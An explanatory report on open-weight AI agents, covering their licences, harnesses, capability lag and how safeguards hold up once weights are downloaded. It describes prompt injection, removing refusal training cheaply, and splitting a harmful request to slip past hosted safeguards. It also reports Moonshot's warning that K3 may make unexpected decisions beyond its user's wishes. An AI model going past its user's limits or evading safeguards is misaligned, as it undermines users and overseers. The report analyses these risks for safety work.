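# Permissively licensed open-weight AI agents and what their spread means for safety work

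## Open weights, agents and the safeguards around them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model on their own machines. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or an authorised host. Since 2025, developers have released open-weight models that can operate software tools, take in very long inputs and work on a task for hours. Many of these have a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify, resell and redistribute them with few conditions.

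Most open-weight models aren't open source, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative's *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition* lists what a programmer would need to fix a faulty AI system: the software that prepared the training data, the software that ran the training, the resulting weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. An open-weight release need contain only the weights. Outsiders can then test the model freely but can't rebuild it, and the Open Source Initiative points out that they will struggle to find out when in training a bias came in. A model can also fall short of the definition because of its licence. Meta published the weights of Llama 2, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the model's licence departs from the open-source criteria.

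Services also offer different levels of access to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes apps that give users only a fixed interface, programming interfaces (APIs) that let other software send requests to a model, and services that let customers retrain a model for their own needs without holding its weights.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

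A language model works on tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and it produces its output one token at a time. Its context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, has a context window of 131,072 tokens, or roughly 100,000 English words.

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters. Many large models have two such numbers, total and active, because they use a "mixture of experts" design. Most of their weights sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 128 experts in each layer and uses 4 of them per token, so only 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters are active at any step. The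 amount of computation depends on the active parameters, but the model needs enough memory for all its parameters because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

At 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would take up about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stored the expert weights at 4.25 bits each, which reduced the file to about 61 gibibytes and let the model run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Larger models still don't fit on one GPU. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, which even at 4 bits each would take up about 344 gigabytes and need at least five such GPUs.

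Running a model is considerably harder than downloading it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that this concentrates the risk from the largest open models among well-resourced actors. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open weights. They also acknowledge a weakness in this argument, which is that one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it, and everyone else then only has to run the modified version.

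People usually make such changes by fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes, or a university might fine-tune one to handle a language that the developer neglected. Tampering is any hostile change to a model's weights or internal workings after release that removes safeguards or adds abilities. Fine-tuning is only one way to do it.

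### One task, step by step

A model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model running in a loop in which it chooses actions, calls tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. The software that runs the loop, called the harness, supplies the tools, memory, permissions and logs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before calling the model, the harness assembles its input from general instructions, a description of each tool (including one that runs shell commands), the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission, the current directory, and the user's request. The model first outputs some reasoning and a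 structured request to run a command that displays the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the earlier input and output, and calls the model again. The model can then request an edit through another tool call. The loop repeats until the model outputs no tool call, only a message telling the user that the diagram has been added.

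The harness can also check each call before acting on it. *From Prompt to Harness* (Li, 2026) describes a small harness that returns a rejection to the model when it calls a tool that doesn't exist, without changing any files. But if a valid call changes a file, that change stays even if the rest of the job fails.

Whoever runs an agent's harness sets its permissions. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) includes the rules on which shell commands need a person's approval as part of the harness. Codex restricts only its built-in shell tool, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. The Codex harness's code is public and works with any model service that follows the same interface, so a user can run it with an open-weight model and choose the permissions.

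Developers now train models using particular harnesses, so much of a model's skill as an agent comes with the downloaded weights rather than from the harness. OpenAI, for example, trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web and run Python code, and it published basic harnesses for both.

Each pass through the loop sends the model the whole history again, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. The context window therefore matters for long-horizon tasks, which take many dependent steps, often hours of work, before anyone can judge success. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which can leave out something that matters later.

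The loop also gives attackers a way in, because whatever a tool returns enters the same input as the user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent that reads it acts against its user's wishes. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to give tool output the lowest priority among their sources of instruction, but this helps only to the extent that the models follow that training.

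### A harmful request, hosted and downloaded

Someone who wants a hosted model to write working code that encrypts a stranger's files and demands a ransom first needs an account, which the hosting company may tie to an identity. A guard model, a separate model that classifies requests, outputs or actions against a safety policy, may then check the request. If the request gets through, the main model is trained to refuse it, and if that fails, a filter may still catch the answer before the user sees it. A patient attacker would split the job into harmless-looking pieces, but OpenAI describes automated systems around its GPT-5.6 models that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. It also reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity and biological abilities for trusted defenders. If all these safeguards fail, the hosting company can close the account and fix the gap.

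Attackers still get through layers of safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But developers rely on these layers for their most capable systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it as a hosted model in September 2026, with stronger protections.

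Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the safeguards built into it, because they are part of the weights. External safeguards run alongside the model, and whoever hosts it can switch them off.

| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Limits what the model knows | Survives |
| Refusal training | Makes the model decline | Survives until someone removes it |
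| Filters and guard models | Run on every request | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Account and identity checks | Decide who gets access | Absent |
| Monitoring | Can reveal misuse over time | The developer sees nothing |
| Patches | Reach all users at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Withdrawal | Ends access | Leaves existing copies working |

The two remaining safeguards, refusal training and filtering of the training data, are both less solid than they look. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how one team undid refusal training in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. Filtering is harder to undo, because fine-tuning can't restore knowledge that a model never had, and Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available. But its results vary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk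 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and another that found it ineffective in gpt-oss. Filtering is weakest in agents with good tools, because a model can use a dangerous fact it never learned if a search tool returns it.

A company that serves an open-weight model to customers can add back the safeguards around it, and OpenAI tells businesses that they will need to in some contexts. This is worth doing because many operators want their agents to behave well, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading the weights to avoid those safeguards.

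### Release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and which OpenAI could not have recalled. Taking a model down from a site will stop many casual users from getting it, but copies on private disks and other sites keep working. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can ensure that those copies receive safety updates.

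A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but release is permanent. This is a reason to test beforehand what a tampered copy could do. Permanence is also part of why users like open weights. A laboratory or hospital that runs its own copy keeps its data in-house, and no supplier can change the model or switch it off.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

Releasing model weights openly was once the norm. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* traces the practice to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, and OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, citing worries about misuse such as spam, then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model nine months later. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and closed release became common as the commercial value of models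 grew. Meta instead released the weights of LLaMA on 24 February 2023, under terms that ruled out commercial use, and followed with Llama 2 under a looser licence that still had restrictions.

In October 2023 the White House ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The resulting report, published in 2024, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model at Christmas 2024 and those of R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025. R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks and was released under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. Within five weeks of V3's release, a sell-off by investors had temporarily cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by more than half a trillion dollars.

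### What keeping pace would mean

Capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months. The lag for hacking may differ from the lag on general benchmarks. If it is similar, a downloadable model as skilled at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could arrive by about September 2027, without the hosted protections that OpenAI thought necessary.

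How much that would matter depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. OpenAI applied this reasoning to gpt-oss. Even after the company deliberately fine-tuned the model for dangerous biology, existing open models came close to matching it on most tests. The comparison is sensible, but each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

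Supporters of open release can fairly argue that it helps safety research, because outside researchers can work directly on models they could otherwise only query. But Casper and colleagues find little research on safety tools made for open-weight models, and they list 16 unsolved technical problems. They also accept that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard. Since not every copy can be kept safe, open safety work might count as keeping pace if, by the time a model with a new ability can be downloaded, developers can measure what a tampered copy would do with that ability, tampering takes more resources than most attackers will commit, and anyone who wants to supervise an agent properly can get the tools to do so.

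## What the licences allow

The MIT licence, which is a few short paragraphs long, lets anyone use, change, share or sell the licensed material. Its only condition is that each copy keeps the licence text and the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is longer and has a few more conditions. People who pass on a modified version must state that they changed it and include the original's NOTICE file, which holds credits. Apache 2.0 also expressly grants patent rights, which users lose if they sue somebody over patents in the material. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a submission to the Open Source Initiative on behalf of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, sets out most of these differences.

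Neither licence restricts harmful use. Someone who uses DeepSeek-R1, an MIT-licensed model, to write ransomware may be committing a crime but hasn't broken the licence. The omission is deliberate. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition rules out discrimination against people, groups or fields of endeavour, so the Initiative would not approve a licence that banned weapons research. Chestek (2026), a lawyer who takes part in the Initiative's reviews, describes software freedom as the ability to do anything you want with the software. Chestek accepts a few conditions, such as giving credit, because they indirectly encourage people to share more.

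### Conditions aimed at large companies

Several developers have added conditions to the MIT licence. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, did so in July 2025 for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Its one added sentence requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently on screen (Moonshot AI, 2025). Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has the same clause with its own name in it.

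Mistral, a French developer, went much further in December 2025 with Devstral 2, a 123-billion-parameter model for coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such licences, quotes the added clause, which withdraws all rights under the licence from anyone whose company or employer took in more than $20 million in the previous month. An engineer at a large bank therefore can't legally try the model on a personal machine without a separate deal. Mistral released the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence.

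Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Under the licence, a company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if the company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue in any 12 months. The threshold counts all of the company's revenue, not just revenue from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

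Whether a company has to sign depends on whether it counts as a "model as a service" business. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, the term covers businesses that give outsiders meaningful control over a model's inputs, parameters or training data. That includes a cloud company that sells K3 through an API, but not a software firm that builds K3 into a contract-checking feature or a service that only relays requests to another host. The software firm and the relay service would still have to display the model's name if they were large enough.

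On the day of release, seven providers offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. One would expect this if the providers were paying Moonshot for permission, but the cost of running such a large model might also explain the matching prices.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8 in August 2026 under two licences. The 27-billion-parameter version has an Apache 2.0 licence and all of the model's features. The 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max has a custom licence, and its downloadable weights handle only text and lack the hosted version's million-token context window. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that large products must credit the model, at the same thresholds as Kimi K2, and that anyone with more than $50 million in yearly revenue needs a separate licence to host the model or build a coding assistant on it. The separate-licence requirement is broader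 than Moonshot's because it includes companies that sell a finished agent.

eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* interprets the split as a way to win customers. Developers build on the free small model, and those who outgrow it either pay for Alibaba's cloud service or negotiate.

### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

In 2025 the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation wrote OpenMDW, a permissive licence specifically for AI models. A model release can include weights, code, documentation and data, and different kinds of law may protect each. Dolan reports that academic researchers found it hard to work out which licence belonged on which part. OpenMDW covers the whole release and grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law. It doesn't oblige a developer to include any particular part, so a company can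 use it for weights alone and keep its training data private.

Version 1.1, which the Linux Foundation published on 28 May 2026, requires people who redistribute the material to keep the licence text and any notices of origin. It places no restrictions on a model's outputs. Users lose all their rights under the licence if they bring a lawsuit claiming that the released material infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a suit against them. Under version 1.0, only patent claims led to this loss of rights.

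The copyright part has been contentious. The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on 13 August 2026, and Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, raised a hypothetical case during the review. An open-source programmer finds that a model is producing code that seems to copy the programmer's own work, which was in the training data, and sues. Fontana asked whether the programmer should then lose the right to use the model and all the code released with it. He didn't claim to know, but he couldn't think of any approved licence that worked this way.

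The Initiative can also reject a licence that meets every point of its written definition. Its rules, which a reviewer quoted in the same thread, allow this when reviewers agree that the licence doesn't ensure software freedom. The review was still open in early September, when RedMonk counted more than 90 messages and thought the objections might prevent approval. The Initiative doesn't appear to have announced a decision since.

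Developers are already using OpenMDW. Nvidia has put 19 models under version 1.1, including the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra. The project's own census, *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), found 48 groups of releases under either version, from 12 groups of publishers. That is a respectable start for a new licence but a small part of the field.

### The newest releases

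The terms of recent models vary widely, even between models from the same company.

| Model (total parameters) | Weights published | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (235 billion) | April 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, state changes |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | July 2025 | Modified MIT | Large products must show its name |
| gpt-oss-120b (117 billion) | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, state changes |
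| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | MIT | Keep notice |
| Devstral 2 (123 billion) | December 2025 | Modified MIT | No rights above $20 million monthly revenue |
| GLM-5 (744 billion) | First half of 2026 | MIT | Keep notice |
| MiniMax M2.7 | After its March 2026 launch | Custom | Commercial use needs written permission |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550 billion) | Mid-2026 | OpenMDW-1.1 | Keep notices; rights end on suing |
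| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) | July 2026 | Custom | Hosts above $20 million a year need an agreement |
| Qwen3.8-27B (27 billion) | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, state changes |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2.4 trillion) | August 2026 | Custom | Hosts and coding assistants above $50 million a year need a licence |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | October 2026 | Custom | Hosts above $20 million a year need a licence |
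| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion) | November 2026 | Custom | Same as Kimi K3 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (35 billion) | December 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Keep notices, state changes |

Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps both of K3's conditions, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports. Meta similarly limits hosting of its 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, while TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0. On 4 December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small agent model that can run on a single graphics card when compressed. IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型* confirms that its licence is Apache 2.0.

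MiniMax, a developer in Shanghai, released M1 under Apache 2.0 in June 2025, and later M2 and M2.5 under MIT. In March 2026, two months after listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange, it launched M2.7 without releasing its weights. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that shareholders wanted revenue that free copies would reduce.

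MiniMax later published M2.7's weights, but under a licence that BestHub describes as MIT-style in name only. Commercial use requires written permission, and the licence defines commercial use so broadly that programmers argued over whether running the model at home to write code counted. The company's latest model, M4, launched on 3 December 2026 and isn't yet available to download.

### Is licensing becoming more permissive?

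In June 2026 there was a decent case that permissive licensing was the default for open-weight models. Google had moved its Gemma models from a custom licence to Apache 2.0, and OpenAI had returned to open weights with the same licence. DeepSeek had replaced an early licence that restricted certain uses and now releases its models on MIT-style terms. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* described permissive licensing as the default among six major laboratories and named Meta's Llama as the only exception, but that was too strong even then, because Kimi K2, Devstral 2 and MiniMax M2.7 all had extra conditions.

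The releases since June make it harder to defend. Small models still usually have standard licences, and Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B, Muse Glimmer and Devstral Small 2 all use Apache 2.0. But every model in the table with at least a trillion parameters has a commercial condition. DeepSeek is the important exception among developers of leading models, and GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are large models with few licence restrictions.

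Whether a release counts as a step back depends on what it is compared with. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) correctly describes the Qwen3.8-Max licence as a departure from the Apache 2.0 terms of Qwen3-235B, Alibaba's flagship of April 2025. But Alibaba had kept its earlier Max models closed, and Meta likewise first offered Muse Spark only as a hosted model. People who want to run a large agent privately have more choice than a year ago, although the biggest cloud companies face stricter terms.

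The study *open source ai discovery*, whose first results came out in October 2025, found Apache 2.0 or MIT licences on 28% of the models in its sample and no identifiable licence on more than half. It also noted that custom licences were becoming more common for flagship models. Standard licences seem more common among the most-used models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla report had a licence that the Initiative had approved.

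In the same report, open models accounted for 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but only 4% of revenue, which may explain why developers want to charge hosts. A developer that pays for training and then lets any cloud company sell the model gets little of that revenue. The pressure to charge hosts will probably grow as training costs rise, so the hosting clauses seem more likely to spread than to disappear.

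### The wait between launch and download

Developers of large models now often sell access before they publish the weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. The wait for K3.1 Pro was 12 days, from 23 October to 4 November. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically take 10 to 14 days, while American developers have often taken 100 or more. Meta, for example, launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April (Ars Technica, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, 2026) and released the open version about six months later. Small models can be released openly with no delay, as Qwen4-35B-A3B was.

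RedMonk argues that these delays once came largely from safety reviews but are now more likely to have commercial causes. MiniMax gives a safety reason for the delay in releasing M4's weights. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company hopes to publish them within a few weeks, after internal and third-party reviews.

Even a delay made for commercial reasons lets outsiders test a model while its developer can still withhold the weights. Eleven days isn't long for that, particularly for agents whose tasks take hours and need repeated runs. Testers who have only the hosted version also can't test how the model behaves once someone alters its weights.

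### Can a licence serve safety?

None of the commercial conditions limits what an agent may do. A criminal group can run Kimi K3 on rented machines while staying far below the thresholds, and would be unlikely to sign an agreement if it exceeded them.

Some licences name forbidden uses. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence makes an acceptable use policy part of the agreement, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) continues the practice. These terms can influence companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect. They might also help against people who strip a model's safeguards and republish it, because if a licence forbade this, the developer could ask a site such as Hugging Face to remove the altered copy. A developer that chose the MIT licence has no such grounds, because that licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

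The legal basis for such a request is uncertain, though, because copyright may not cover weights. Copyright protects works that people create, and weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. Dolan, quoted in TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, says that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable works. RedMonk agrees that the law isn't settled.

Doubt about whether anyone owns rights in the weights matters much more for restrictive licences than for permissive ones. If nobody does, a person who downloads an MIT-licensed model loses very little, because the licence already let them use it. But a developer that wants to ban a use needs some right to enforce. It could argue that the user agreed to a contract, though this is harder to argue against someone who got the file from a friend or another site and never accepted the terms. Patents or database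 rights might give the developer some protection, depending on the country.

Even a clearly valid ban would be difficult to enforce against an anonymous user, because a developer that learned of an attack would still have to find the attacker. By then the police would have stronger grounds to act than a breach of licence. A licence also seems unlikely to deter anyone who already accepts the risk of prison.

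Licence terms are much easier to enforce against hosting companies. Databricks, which offers Kimi models to business customers, reserves the right to suspend anyone it reasonably suspects of breaking its terms for those models. Ollama, a company that helps people run open models, got a commercial licence from MiniMax before offering M2.7 as a cloud service. Developers could therefore use clauses like K3's for safety. Moonshot, for example, could require hosts to filter dangerous requests and watch for misuse as a condition of its agreements with them. That would protect users of the large hosts and people attacked through them, but it would do nothing about private copies. It would also put the model further outside the accepted meaning of open source.

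### What permissive terms give safety researchers

Safety research often involves doing things to a model that its developer wouldn't want a customer to do. Researchers remove its refusals to see how long they last, or train it to deceive so they can test ways of catching deception. MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW let researchers do this without asking permission, and publish the altered weights so others can repeat the experiment. Researchers with their own copy can also continue a study if the developer withdraws the model partway through.

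Permission to reuse outputs also helps. A team training a guard model needs many examples of good and bad agent behaviour, and another model can generate them cheaply. Dolan notes that commercial providers have included terms restricting the use of outputs. OpenMDW expressly places no restrictions on them.

Use restrictions can hinder safety work. A ban on generating malicious code, read literally, would also stop a team from measuring how readily a model writes it. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers and public bodies unsure whether the Llama terms permit their intended use, which suggests that the question comes up.

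The commercial limits affect fewer researchers, but some of those they affect are well placed to find problems. Devstral 2's revenue limit excludes safety teams at every large technology company unless their employer negotiates different terms. MiniMax M2.7's licence allows personal research but could require a firm that tests models for paying clients to get written permission from MiniMax first. Kimi K3's hosting clause doesn't affect most university groups.

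## How capable the downloadable agents are

Several of the leading open-weight agents of 2026 can take in a million tokens, and some have worked unattended for a day or two. When their weights came out, the strongest typically matched closed models that were two to six months old. They are somewhat further behind at hacking, especially in long, multi-step attacks.

### Releases since mid-2025

The table mixes several measures because no agent benchmark covers the whole period. Developers stop reporting a test once most models do well on it. The Epoch index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one general scale, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly 8 points apart. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE test software engineering, Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, and BrowseComp tests web research. The models' developers reported the scores on these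 four tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, produces the other two indices.

| Model | Weights public | Parameters, total (active) | Context in tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion (5 billion) | 131,000 | Epoch index 141 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 256,000 | Epoch index 146 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 754 billion | 200,000 | Epoch index 150 |
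| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 1 trillion | – | Epoch index 152; SWE-Bench Pro 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 1 million | Level with Kimi K2.6 on public agent tests |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | 428 billion (23 billion) | 1 million | SWE-Bench Pro 59; BrowseComp 83.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 753 billion (40 billion) | 1 million | Terminal-Bench 82.7; DeepSWE 46.2 |
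| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1 million | Terminal-Bench 88.3; DeepSWE 67.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 27 billion | – | Artificial Analysis index 52 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – | Progress Index 337 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | – | Progress Index 323 |

The weights of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out six weeks apart, but K3 does much better on long tasks. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 scored 42 on SWE Marathon, a software engineering test, and GLM-5.2 scored 13. The best closed model in that comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 40.

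Smaller models have improved too. Willison reports that in August Qwen3.8-27B came within one point on the Artificial Analysis index of GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. Willison also found that the Qwen model reasons at excessive length by default. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model that came second among open-weight models on five agent tests, behind only GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters. Size still helps on harder tasks. DeepSeek found that its smaller V4-Flash matched V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but fell behind on the most complex tasks.

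### Reading a million tokens

Million-token context windows spread quickly in 2026. Z.ai extended its models' context window from 200,000 tokens in GLM-5.1 to a million in GLM-5.2 within ten weeks. Tencent went from 256,000 in Hy3 to a million in Hy4 Preview in under two months.

The obstacle to longer inputs had been the computation required for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier token, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. This is a particular problem for agents because their histories keep growing. MiniMax M2 used full attention in all its layers and could handle at most 192,000 tokens. In *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company explained that it preferred full attention for large models, but it switched to a method that needs less computation for M3.

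*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes that method. The model divides the history into blocks of 128 tokens. For each new token, a small indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score and rates each block by its highest-scoring token. It then picks 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the new token. The model runs exact attention over only those blocks, so it covers at most 2,048 tokens however long the input is.

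Full attention requires computation proportional to N², where N is the number of tokens. In MiniMax's method, the computationally intensive part is proportional to N × 2,048, and only the indexer's lightweight scan still grows with N². On a 109-billion-parameter test model, Lai and colleagues found that the method cut attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4 at a million tokens, with about the same benchmark scores. Speed improved less, by a factor of 14.2 for reading the input and 7.6 for producing output.

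DeepSeek-V4 also shrinks the KV cache, the memory where a model keeps intermediate results for each earlier token, by merging neighbouring entries. One of its two attention mechanisms compresses the entries moderately and then selects the relevant ones, while the other compresses them much more and uses them all. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), at a million tokens V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's previous model needed.

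A model that accepts a million tokens may still miss things in them. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-context tests. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists a test of retrieving several items scattered through a million tokens, on which V4-Pro scored 41% and Gemini 89%. An agent with that weakness could lose track of a restriction its user gave hours earlier.

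### Training models to act

Attention that needs less compute makes long tasks practical, but a model also has to learn to do them. Developers teach this largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task with working tools, a program or another model scores the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to higher scores more likely.

For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, each on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. This model writes its own answers, and training shifts its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists.

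MiniMax added simulated users to its model's training. The Decoder's *MiniMax M3* describes a framework that imitates how programmers refine their requirements, discuss possible solutions and react to partial results. This gives the model practice at working with someone over many turns, which isolated commands would not.

Coding suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the result. A model that reads an error message, fixes the fault and reruns the test will score better than one that stops after its first attempt, so this training rewards persistence and checking. It can also make a model overstep. Moonshot trained K3 with an emphasis on long, difficult tasks, and warns that because of this K3 may make unexpected decisions for its user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises users to write explicit limits into K3's instructions. Written limits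 work only if the model follows them, so it would be wise to restrict the harness's permissions as well.

Some agents also divide their work among sub-agents. Kimi K2.6 can run up to 300 of them at once, with up to 4,000 steps each, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*. K3 used more than 20 to analyse 391 gravitational-wave events. Sub-agents save time on jobs that split neatly into parts, but a person supervising 300 of them may have more than a million steps to check.

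### Long runs by MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3

MiniMax had M3 reproduce a 2025 research paper, *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. M3 worked for almost twelve hours without intervention, made 18 commits (saved versions of its code), produced 23 figures and confirmed the paper's key findings. The reproduction scored 0.650, apparently out of 1, so it was useful but far from complete.

In another test, M3 had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on a GPU. This kernel multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, one of the most computationally demanding parts of running a large model. M3 started with a task description, a script for measuring speed, and a code skeleton that didn't work. Over about 24 hours it submitted 147 versions and raised the kernel's performance from 7.6% to 71.3% of an Nvidia Hopper chip's peak. The best version was number 145, which came after several long stretches without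 improvement. MiniMax estimates that experienced teams need one to two weeks for this kind of work.

Most of the other models MiniMax tried stopped after a few dozen attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 finished just behind M3 but needed far fewer attempts. The run is therefore good evidence that M3 keeps going, but weaker evidence that it is unusually good at engineering. M3 could also measure its progress after every attempt, which isn't possible in most long jobs. A few published successes also can't show how often similar runs fail.

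In Moonshot's longest example, a single 48-hour run, K3 used open-source design tools to design and verify a chip for running a very small language model. In simulation, the chip produces more than 8,700 tokens a second. Moonshot calls this an early proof of concept, which seems fair because the design has been tested only in simulation.

### Measuring the lag

As a formula, the capability lag at a score s is:

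L(s) = T_open(s) − T_closed(s)

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the gap between the dates when closed and open-weight models first reached the same score, covering major releases since May 2024. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the firm's main index changes its tests between versions.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days. By the same method, the lag was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the highest-scoring American open-weight model.

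The lag between closed and open-weight models depends on which dates are used. It is 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and closed models had publicly reached its level 93 days earlier. Closed developers may also have reached that level privately before September.

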